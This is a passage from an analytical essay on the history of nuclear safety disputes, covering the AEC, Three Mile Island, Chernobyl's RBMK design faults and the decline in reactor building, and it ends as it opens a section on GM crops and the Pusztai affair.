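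At this point, the AEC worried most about opposition from commercial rivals. The coal lobby had been asking why taxpayers should insure reactors if they were safe. In the spring of 1965, the two sides agreed to an informal truce. The coal lobby would stop attacking reactors over safety, and the AEC would stop attacking coal plants over air pollution, which was already harming people.

### The emergency-cooling tests and hearings

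Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many were designed to produce 800 megawatts or more, though engineers had experience only with plants of up to about 200 megawatts. In October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if the core of a large reactor melted, the containment might not hold. From then on, public safety depended on preventing a meltdown. That in turn depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at anything close to full scale.

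The AEC had been planning a special reactor for such tests since the early 1960s, but progress was slow. Despite complaints from its own safety staff, the agency moved money from this project to breeder reactor development. Some of the work on the problem itself was therefore not done, as Russell's account predicts. The immediate cause was the AEC's preference for building new reactors over studying the ones it had already licensed, and that preference need not have come from loyalty to a camp.

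In preliminary experiments in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a small simulated core with electricity, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break as the cooling water. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and water flowed through it differently, so the result did not prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail. But nobody had predicted it, which cast doubt on the methods used to predict how those systems would perform.

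The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly. For a time it withheld the results even from its congressional overseers, and in June 1971 it issued interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower power. Once the news got out, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, criticized the rules as vague. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories expressed similar reservations more mildly.

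Public hearings on the rules began in January 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. Daniel Ford, who was still in his twenties, helped lead the challenge. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, an account that Princeton University put online in 2019, quotes his August 1972 testimony that he was astonished by how many people at the hearing disagreed with the AEC's official position. In September 1972, 60 environmental groups asked Congress for a thorough study of reactor safety, according to Environmental History's *This Day in History*.

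The hearings were bitter and brought the AEC bad publicity, but they also improved the rules. In December 1973 the AEC issued a final version, which Walker and Wellock describe as making small but important changes. One lowered the temperature limit for the fuel's metal cladding in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The special test reactor in Idaho finally ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than engineers had predicted. The critics were right that the AEC lacked evidence for its confidence in emergency cooling, but the systems turned out to work better than the critics had feared.

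By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) no longer existed. Critics had long objected that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the industry wanted faster licensing. In 1974, after an oil embargo had made energy an urgent issue, Congress gave promotion to one new agency and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### Alvin Weinberg and the price of candour

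Alvin Weinberg is the best-known American insider to lose his job after raising safety concerns. He had proposed cooling submarine reactors with ordinary water, the design from which most American power reactors descend. He became director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1955 and led it for 18 years. In his 1994 memoir, he recalls being speechless when Holifield, exasperated with him at a meeting, told him that if he was worried about the safety of reactors "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy".

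Weinberg's memoir, excerpted in Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg's autobiography* (2022), also gives other reasons for his departure. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, was fully committed to a breeder cooled by liquid metal, while Weinberg was promoting a rival breeder fuelled by uranium dissolved in molten salt. Shaw had little confidence in a laboratory that kept pushing another reactor and was also "being troublesome" about safety. Weinberg had also called nuclear energy a Faustian bargain. Holifield disliked Weinberg's plans to take the national laboratories into environmental research.

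The popular version, in which Weinberg lost his laboratory for telling the truth about safety, therefore leaves out a lot. It rests on a private conversation that Weinberg recalled some twenty years later, and supporters of molten-salt reactors have their own reasons for repeating it. Still, Weinberg had no motive to invent a remark that made him look naive, and he was clearly not an opponent of nuclear power. If Weinberg remembered the conversation correctly, Holifield treated concern about safety as a reason to doubt whether someone belonged in the field, much as Russell describes.

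After his removal from Oak Ridge, Weinberg founded an energy research institute, and he later called leaving the best thing that could have happened to him. Writing in the Wilson Quarterly at 64, he argued that nuclear power might have avoided many of its troubles if the country had put all its reactors on perhaps 25 remote sites, among people used to handling radioactivity. He also recalled that in the early days engineers almost never compared the inherent safety of different reactor types, because they assumed they could make any type safe by adding equipment. When he later promoted designs that could not melt down, he found that the industry "was not about to embrace" a reactor described as safer than the ones it was selling. Nobody knows whether his molten-salt reactor would have been safer in commercial use, since no one built one on that scale.

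### The Rasmussen report

In 1972 the AEC commissioned a new study to calculate the chance of a severe accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it, and the NRC published the final report in October 1975 as WASH-1400. There had been too few accidents to calculate the chance from past cases, so Rasmussen's team broke each possible accident into smaller failures whose frequency engineers could estimate.

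The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree traces a system's possible failure back to pumps, valves, switches and people. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of these smaller failures if all of them must happen for the system to fail, and adds the probabilities if any one failure would be enough. Adding is accurate when the probabilities are small.

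As an invented example, suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Two emergency pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, and either can cool the core. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If the containment then fails one time in ten, the yearly chance of a large release of radioactivity is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 100 million.

If one in ten of each pump's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a fire in a shared cable tray, the chance that both fail rises to 0.001 + 0.009², or about one in 925. A large release becomes eleven times as likely, at about one in nine million a year. Each pump is as reliable as before, but the analyst had overlooked a connection between them.

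In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks when he set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including systems meant to back each other up.

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 a year for each reactor. Its executive summary gave the chance that 100 reactors would kill a given American in any year as one in five billion, far below the risk from fires, dam failures or plane crashes. The NRC then asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The panel reported in 1978 that the method was sound and the best available, but that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The panel couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. It also found that the summary,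 the only part most people would read, described the report badly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

The pro side did admit a fault in this case, since the regulator commissioned criticism of a study favorable to its industry and then publicly acted on that criticism. The rest of WASH-1400 also contained a useful warning that small leaks, minor faults and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break on which engineers and regulators had concentrated, but few people in the industry acted on it in time.

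### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system came on as designed. But the instruments did not show clearly what was happening, and the operators, who did not realize the reactor was losing water, reduced the emergency flow to a trickle. About half the core melted before experts worked out the problem and flooded it with water.

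The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies of the surrounding population over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But for several days officials contradicted one another, partly over whether a hydrogen bubble might explode, and about 144,000 people left the area. A poll soon afterwards was the first to find more Americans against building new plants than in favour, though Walker and Wellock note that most people did not want to close the existing ones.

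President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that after years without harm to the public, "the belief that nuclear power plants are sufficiently safe grew into a conviction". It blamed that conviction for the failure to take steps that could have prevented the accident. The commission wanted the industry to assume that nuclear power is dangerous by nature and to keep asking whether its safeguards were enough.

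The commission also found that a similar but milder accident had happened before. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned his colleagues in writing that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core, but the company sent operators no new instructions before March 1979.

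Nobody seems to have called this engineer a traitor, but his warning got lost among departments that each thought another was dealing with it. People convinced that plants are safe can neglect safety work without any hostility towards the person who raises a problem, because the warning seems less urgent to them than other business. Russell's signs would not reveal such a case, because the insider spoke and nobody punished him, even though the problem went unaddressed.

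### What the opponents got right, and which fixes they resisted

Three Mile Island vindicated the critics' most general claim, that no one could make something as complex as a nuclear plant foolproof. The critics had also been right about several specific sites. In 1970 the AEC announced plans to bury highly radioactive waste in an old salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, without having studied the geology thoroughly. The state geologist and other scientists objected, and by 1972 the AEC had to concede that their concerns were well founded.

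Opponents also did safety work that the AEC had neglected, as a comparison of two Californian sites shows. At Malibu, local landowners hired Barclay Kamb, a geologist, who argued that an earthquake could well shift the ground under the reactor. The AEC's staff had earlier persuaded government geologists to describe the chance of this as "negligible" instead of "very low". After 41 days of hearings, the licensing board refused to disregard the danger and required a stronger design, and the utility eventually gave up the project. At San Onofre, farther down the coast, the descriptions of the ground were similar, but no one asked whether it might shift. The reactor got its permit with almost no opposition, and geologists later found faults offshore.

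Other warnings were exaggerated. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory that the AEC funded, said that radiation would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Gofman called the AEC's standards "legalized murder". But most plants released less than 3% of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1% in gases, and hardly anyone lived right beside a plant. Even if everyone had received 1% of the permitted dose, their own method would have given about 320 cases a year, and real exposures were far lower. They did have a point about the rules, which allowed far more radiation than the plants needed to release. The two men later accused the AEC and their laboratory of cutting their staff and funds in retaliation.

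Gofman and Tamplin first asked the AEC to make its radiation limits ten times stricter. In 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that would in effect make them about a hundred times stricter. By then the pair wanted no releases at all, which is hardly possible for a nuclear plant. Many other critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the targets, partly because it had concealed things before.

Some opponents went further and withheld cooperation from safety measures. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an emergency plan, including evacuation, for the area within ten miles of each plant. It couldn't force states to take part, so a state could try to block a plant by refusing. New York did this at Shoreham, on Long Island, and Massachusetts did it at Seabrook, just over its border in New Hampshire. Both states said evacuation was impossible, and they may have sincerely believed this because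 of crowded roads and beaches, but an official who expects an accident has more reason to plan for one. Shoreham never entered commercial service, but Seabrook did after the NRC ruled in 1988 that it could review a plan drawn up by the utility instead and assume that states would help in a real emergency.

Waste is a harder case. In 1976 California banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of highly radioactive waste permanently, so Californians who opposed new reactors had a reason to hope that nobody would find a solution. When Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, anti-nuclear groups joined the fight against it, and the country still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants. But Nevada's politicians had a simpler reason to object, which was that the waste came from other states. Resistance to repositories shows that opponents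 could block a fix, but it is weaker evidence that they did so to keep the problem alive.

Utilities fixed other problems despite the hostility. In the late 1960s environmentalists attacked nuclear plants for discharging warm water that could harm fish. Utilities resisted building cooling towers because of the cost, then found lawsuits and delays more expensive. By 1971 most new plants on inland waterways included cooling systems, and the controversy died out.

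### An industry that inspected itself

In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the American utilities that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff borrowed from other companies, examine how people at a plant work and grade the plant's performance. INPO sends its findings to the company's chief executive and tells executives at the other companies how each plant did. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies had a selfish reason to accept this scrutiny, because another accident at any reactor could have closed all of them.

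INPO used that pressure on the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, and a blunt letter from its president to the owner's board helped force out the company's leaders. Exposing a weakness at a fellow member's plant was now part of an insider's job, whereas twenty years earlier industry representatives had urged the AEC to keep its accident study from the public.

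American reactors' performance improved a great deal. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they would have produced running at full power all year. That share rose to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and has usually been above 90% since. More output does not by itself mean more safety, but unplanned automatic shutdowns, which strain safety equipment, also fell, from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

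INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. After the accident the NRC tightened operator training, promoted the use of simulators, stationed at least two inspectors at each site and began to collect reports of malfunctions systematically, so that a warning like the earlier malfunction at Davis-Besse would not go unnoticed again. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two bodies. The industry remained critical of the NRC, and a 1994 report for its main trade group called the regulator's policies a "serious threat" to nuclear energy. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which may make its inspections franker but means the public has to take them on trust. Both bodies also failed to notice that acid was eating away the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, until workers found a large cavity there in 2002.

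Even so, INPO is good evidence that people who support a technology and make their living from it can look for its dangers and penalize colleagues who neglect them. The nuclear industry did this without first settling its dispute with its opponents, but only after it had seen at Three Mile Island what neglect could lead to. The arrangement worked partly because a few dozen companies ran the same kind of plant and shared the consequences of failure.

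### Parties and public opinion

At first, both parties supported nuclear power but disagreed about who should build the reactors. In 1956 Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, both Democrats, proposed that the government build six pilot reactors because they thought the Eisenhower administration was moving too slowly. In 1964 one of the sharpest critics of the insurance law in Congress was John Saylor, a Republican from Pennsylvania's coal country.

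The parties later moved apart on nuclear power. In 1980 the Democratic platform promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as alternatives became available. Mario Cuomo and Michael Dukakis, the governors who fought the Shoreham and Seabrook plants, were both Democrats. By then American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and orders later fell in other countries too.

Republicans still favour nuclear power more than Democrats do, but the two parties are far from opposed on it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten American adults favoured building more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. Support had risen in both parties, to roughly seven in ten Republicans and about half of Democrats. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a bill that included measures to speed up the licensing of new reactors.

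## Chernobyl and the decline in reactor building

On 26 April 1986, seven years after Three Mile Island, a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test and scattered radioactive material over much of Europe. The reactor had two serious design faults that its designers had known about before the accident. Russell cites the accident as one example of how neglected risks can destroy a technology's benefits.

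### Two faults in the reactor

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses water to carry off heat and graphite to slow neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones, so the chain reaction depends on the graphite. The water absorbs some of the neutrons. When it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, while the graphite keeps slowing the rest, so the chain reaction speeds up and the extra heat makes more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "void" means a steam bubble. In most Western reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the chain reaction.

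The strength of this effect depended on the state of the fuel. Nearly all the neutrons from splitting uranium appear at once. The rest, fewer than 1%, appear up to a minute or so later, and this delay makes a reactor slow enough to control. Engineers call the delayed share β. A disturbance that adds more than one β lets the chain reaction grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can then multiply many times within a second. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, losing all the cooling water from an RBMK would subtract about two β with fresh fuel but add four or five with well-used fuel.

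The second fault was in the control rods. Each rod had a section that absorbs neutrons, with a length of graphite hanging below it. When an operator pulled a rod all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Fully inserting the rod again took 18 seconds. As it started down, the graphite displaced the water below. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, power at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing section arrived.

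This hardly mattered when plenty of rods were partly inserted. Calculations made after the accident showed that with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, an emergency shutdown quickly and strongly reduced the chain reaction. With 15, the minimum the rules allowed, it removed less than one β of reactivity in the first six seconds. With seven, the shutdown system sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

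At Chernobyl, engineers were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The reactor first ran at half power for about 11 hours, which was not part of the test, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. Power then fell almost to nothing. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it again, but reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, and went ahead with the test. As the turbine slowed, so did the pumps it was driving, and more water turned to steam. The head of the government's inquiry told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the command to shut down came 36 seconds after the test began and the explosion followed within about six seconds, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986).

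Nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. The IAEA's advisers thought that steam probably started it and that the descending control rods were probably decisive.

### What the designers knew and what they told operators

The first full-scale warning came on 30 November 1975, when a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK reactor at Leningrad and radioactivity escaped. The historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina treat this accident as a precursor to Chernobyl. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But in May 1976 a commission set up by the ministry that designed the reactors recommended work on a faster shutdown system to counteract the effect of steam. Nobody built one until after Chernobyl, and the managers of the other RBMK plants never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

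Much of this history comes from a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, whose 1991 report is an annex to INSAG-7. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl, so he may have been inclined to defend its staff, but the IAEA's advisers reached similar conclusions about the design.

To reduce the steam problem, the designers decided in 1976 to use richer fuel and add automatic controls, which made the reactor steadier. But as the fuel burned up, the steam effect again approached five β. In 1977 the chief designer proposed that an emergency signal should also push short rods into the core from below, which would have offset the rod fault. Most plants never adopted this change, and the reactor that exploded did not have it.

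Engineers observed the rod fault in late 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl. The institute in charge of the science warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. It asked for better rods and, until they were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The chief designer told the other plants that restrictions and design changes would follow. Neither followed, and the advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many engineers seem to have believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

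Operators knew they had to keep the equivalent of 15 rods in the core, but thought this was to keep power evenly spread. Their instructions omitted the fact that having fewer rods strengthened the steam effect and could turn an emergency shutdown into a surge. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the number, and no alarm sounded when the number fell too low.

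### How the blame moved from the operators to the design

Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident in Vienna in August 1986. The IAEA's advisers accepted most of it in their first report, *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. They described a highly improbable series of violations by the operators. The Soviet account admitted the steam effect, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that month, but it left out the rod fault. Western analysts found that steam alone could not easily explain such a fast surge and looked for another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod fault in 1987.

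Six years after INSAG-1, the advisers withdrew or changed several of its charges.

| Charge against the operators in INSAG-1 | Revised finding in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved this; it did not affect the accident but showed a careless attitude |
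| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They left too few rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than INSAG-1 had recognized, but the operators did not know why |

The advisers still severely criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, but also called it "reprehensible" that people had known about the rod fault for so long without removing it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, complained in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 repeated a mistake about how the cooling water had begun to boil. He had a personal interest in the question because the Soviet authorities had imprisoned him for his part in the accident.

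### State secrecy or tribalism

The Soviet designers kept information from the reactors' operators, who would be the first to die in an accident. They had no domestic anti-nuclear movement to hide it from, because the Soviet Union had no open debate over nuclear power. Russell's account of tribalism explains why people would hide a weakness from opponents, but not why they would hide it from colleagues who needed to know.

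Soviet institutions are a simpler explanation. The ministry that designed the reactors also made nuclear weapons, and until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety was one of its divisions. Like the AEC in the United States, the ministry was checking its own work, but the Soviet Union had no courts, public hearings or free press to expose what it missed. The KGB, the security service, had watched the Chernobyl plant since the design stage and recorded many construction flaws. It sent its findings to the Communist Party rather than to the specialists who could have acted on them, according to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026). Plants also had output targets to meet.

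The evidence for tribalism comes mainly from what Soviet leaders said to one another. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) is a record of the meeting of 3 July 1986 by Anatoly Chernyaev, an aide to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev recalled that Nikolai Dollezhal, a senior reactor designer, had raised concerns and that others had then called him incompetent and humiliated him in front of foreign journalists. When Gorbachev accused Meshkov, a deputy minister, of protecting his own reputation, Meshkov replied, "I am trying to defend the nuclear energy industry". Shasharin, an official at the energy ministry, admitted he had known the reactor was unreliable but said "you will not find it in the papers" because there had been great resistance. Another speaker said they had created a legend of absolute safety.

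All this sounds very like Russell's description of a pro side. But the concerns Dollezhal published in a party journal in 1979 were about putting reactors in densely populated areas, not about the faults of the RBMK, a reactor his own institute had designed and failed to correct. The ministries and scientific institutes at the meeting all favoured nuclear power. They were defending their territory, and everyone there had a reason to blame somebody else.

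Yegor Ligachev, a senior member of the Politburo, said that the West wanted to use the accident to discredit the Soviet leadership. Gorbachev called for full openness, yet on 19 July 1986 the Politburo publicly blamed gross negligence, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence* (1986). According to Savranskaya's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2020), its members knew by then that the design was also at fault. Supporters of nuclear power in the West had a motive to believe the public version, because blaming careless Soviet operators implied that Western plants were safe. According to Nuclear Engineering International, their spokesmen stressed how different the RBMK reactor was from Western designs but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

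Secrecy and pressure for output explain what happened in the years before the accident better than tribalism does. An industry can therefore deny risks and punish a candid insider, two of Russell's signs, even when there is no public debate to polarize. Tribalism may explain why people so readily accepted a misleading account of the accident afterwards.

The faults also seem to have been fixable. Within six weeks of the accident, Soviet officials announced measures that included more absorbers in the core and a higher minimum number of control rods. They later replaced the rods, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate emergency system that works in 2.5 seconds. Much of this resembled proposals engineers had made before 1986.

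### When the decline in building began

Russell argues that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan severely curtailed nuclear power. Russell notes that the net capacity added per year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of the rate immediately before Chernobyl.

World nuclear capacity grew from about 133 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 1980 to 246 GW at the end of 1985, or nearly 23 GW a year. From the end of 1990 to the end of 2010, it grew from about 318 GW to 375 GW, or less than 3 GW a year, about an eighth of the earlier rate. The number of new reactors fell just as sharply, from 33 connected to the grid in each of 1984 and 1985 to about four a year between 1991 and 2010.

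Construction starts began to fall before Three Mile Island and a decade before Chernobyl, so these numbers do not show that accidents caused the fall in new connections. Starts, which show more directly when companies and governments lost interest, peaked at more than 40 in 1976 and had dropped to less than half of that by the early 1980s. New connections still reached record levels in 1984 and 1985 because utilities had typically started building those reactors in the mid-1970s. Connections would have dropped steeply around 1990 even if Chernobyl had never happened.

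Gorbachev made a similar mistake about timing when he told the Politburo that the Americans had not built a single new unit since their big accident. American utilities placed their last order in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. They continued to complete older orders for years after the accident.

Slower growth in electricity demand probably best explains why reactor building began to decline in the United States. Before the 1973 oil crisis, the country's electricity use grew by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. Growth afterwards was closer to 2.5%, at which doubling takes 28 years. Utilities no longer needed the plants they had ordered for the faster growth, and they cancelled many coal plants as well as reactors.

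Rising costs made this worse. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was supposed to cost less than $100 million when its owner announced it in the 1960s, but it had cost more than $5 billion by the time the owner gave it up. High interest rates made every delay expensive. Part of the increase came from safety rules that changed while plants were under construction, especially after the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island. It is therefore misleading to treat cost and regulation as alternatives to Russell's explanation. If engineers discover a hazard late, utilities have to rebuild half-finished plants, so neglecting the risk reduces the benefits by raising the price.

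Cheap gas helps explain why American utilities did not return to nuclear power, but it came too late to explain why they turned away from it in the 1970s. Efficient gas plants spread in the 1990s, and shale gas became plentiful in the United States after about 2008. The French state kept building reactors through the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Construction in France slowed mainly because reactors already supplied about three quarters of French electricity by 1990, which left little room for more.

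Accidents also had effects that these causes cannot explain. At the July 1986 meeting, the Ukrainian party leader asked to stop work on a nuclear plant near Kyiv, and Gorbachev suggested that the Soviet legislature decide the future of plants in Crimea and near Minsk. The Crimean and Minsk plants never ran as nuclear plants, though the Soviet economy's collapse would have endangered them anyway. The Fukushima accident happened just as reactor building was recovering. Work began on 16 reactors in 2010 but only four in 2011.

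The recovery since then has been narrow. Ten reactors joined the grid in 2015 and another ten in 2016, the most in any year since the 1980s, according to *For Second Year In A Row, Nuclear Industry Sees 10 Reactor Startups* (Dalton, 2017). The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts 11 construction starts in 2025 in its *Global highlights for 2025*, and says that only 2009 and 2010 had more in the past 40 years. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts ten. Nearly all of the new projects are in China. Over two decades the world opened 104 reactors and closed 101, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). China opened 51 and closed none, so the rest of the world had a net loss of 48.

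The IEA also found that 94% of the reactors begun in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. Soviet engineers left the RBMK's faults uncorrected, yet Russia is now one of the leading exporters of reactors. Chernobyl evidently did not prevent construction where governments wanted reactors and were willing to finance them. The history supports a weaker claim than Russell's, namely that accidents deepened and prolonged a decline with mainly economic causes.

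### The countries that decided to leave

Russell also names five European countries that had abandoned nuclear power or planned to. Their decisions are better evidence for his claim than the totals, because several were made soon after an accident.

| Country | Decision | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the last reactors closed in 1990 | No reactors; in 2025 the government approved a bill to allow new ones |
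| Belgium | A 2003 law required all seven reactors to close by 2025 | Parliament repealed the law in 2025; five reactors have closed and two may run until 2035 |
| Germany | A 2002 law set a phase-out; the government extended the deadlines in 2010, then reversed itself after Fukushima | No reactors; the last three closed in April 2023 |
| Spain | A 2019 agreement set closures between 2027 and 2035 | Seven reactors still run; in 2025 the owners of the first two due to close asked to keep them until 2030 |
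| Switzerland | Voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017 | Four reactors still run, with no closing date in law; in 2025 the government proposed lifting the ban |

Italy's vote came 19 months after Chernobyl, and Fukushima clearly changed policy in Germany and Switzerland. Belgium passed its law 17 years after Chernobyl, when Green parties were in the government. Spain's utilities were deep in debt when the country stopped work on several reactors in 1984, two years before Chernobyl.

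Some governments have since reversed their decisions to phase out nuclear power, but reactors can still close after a reversal. Two of the three Belgian reactors that shut in 2025 closed after parliament had repealed the phase-out. World Nuclear Association staff attribute all three closures to politics. Taiwan, which is not on Russell's list, also closed its last reactor that year, according to GRS, a German organization that studies nuclear safety.

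### What replacing a reactor with fossil fuel costs in health

The Belgian closures, which removed about 2 GW of capacity, allow a rough estimate of how much electricity a country loses when it gives up nuclear power. Reactors worldwide produced 83.7% of their maximum possible output in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, 2 GW would produce about 14.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year (2 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.837).

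In 2007 Anil Markandya, an economist, and Paul Wilkinson, an epidemiologist, estimated in The Lancet how many deaths European power plants cause, mainly through air pollution: about 24.5 per TWh for coal, 2.8 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. About 40 more people would die each year if gas plants replaced all the lost output, or about 360 more if coal plants did. Gas is the more realistic assumption, since Belgium closed its last coal plant in 2016.

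Both numbers are probably too high for Europe today, because plants have become cleaner since 2007 and wind, solar or imports will replace some of the output. But the numbers leave out any harm from climate change.

Chernobyl killed 30 workers and firefighters within weeks, and about 15 people later died of thyroid cancer, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies projected an eventual toll of up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed. Replacing the three Belgian reactors with coal would cause 4,000 deaths in about 11 years, while replacing them with gas would cause that many in about a century.

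## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the Philippines

David Cameron's advisers at Downing Street had genetically modified crops in mind as the precedent when they worried about AI. Farmers have grown these crops commercially since the mid-1990s. Nobody has shown that eating an approved one made anyone ill, yet most countries in the European Union (EU) grow none. The history of these crops starts with scientists who announced a possible danger in their own work, whereas the AEC withheld its accident study.

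### What Asilomar settled

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. About 150 people, mostly American scientists but including 16 journalists, met at Asilomar the following February to decide what to do next (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*). The scientists hoped to make drugs such as insulin in bacteria, but they were terrified of creating a new disease by accident. They agreed that most of the work could go on under precautions matched to its danger. The riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

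Their openness did not calm the public, at least at first. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and Congress debated bills to regulate the research. According to Distillations, a history-of-science magazine, the MIT biologist Ethan Signer called the technique an "invitation for abuse" on television while Berg sat beside him. One scientist complained to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". James Watson publicly regretted signing the 1974 appeal.

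But the alarm had mostly faded by the early 1980s, after years of experiments without harm. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), written by two of the scientists who had raised the issue, describes the meeting as the start of an exceptional era for research and public discussion of science policy.

The crop dispute was about questions that nobody at Asilomar had to decide, such as who may own a seed and whether shoppers should be told what they are eating. The meeting dealt with microbes in laboratories, and nobody made a GM plant until 1983. The organizers had kept ethics and weapons off the agenda, and the resulting guidelines bound researchers with federal money, not companies. According to a critique republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that monitors biotechnology, Asilomar's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern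 themselves. That idea would not have reassured European shoppers twenty years later, because they were dealing with Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company that had not earned the trust Berg's group gained by interrupting its own work.

### Árpád Pusztai's potatoes

Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, was an authority on lectins, proteins that some plants make and that can harm insects. The Scottish agriculture department had funded research at the institute on how to test GM food. Pusztai's group fed some rats potatoes carrying a lectin gene from the snowdrop, and fed others ordinary potatoes with or without added lectin. If rats did badly on the modified potatoes but well on ordinary potatoes with added lectin, the cause would be the process of modification and not the lectin.

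In August 1998 Pusztai said on the British television programme *World in Action* that the modified potatoes had stunted the rats' growth and damaged their immune systems. He had not published the work. The institute supported him at first but suspended him within days, saying he had no evidence for the claim (FWi, *Pusztai's GM work 'flawed'*, 1999). It also confiscated his data, barred him from speaking publicly and did not renew his contract.

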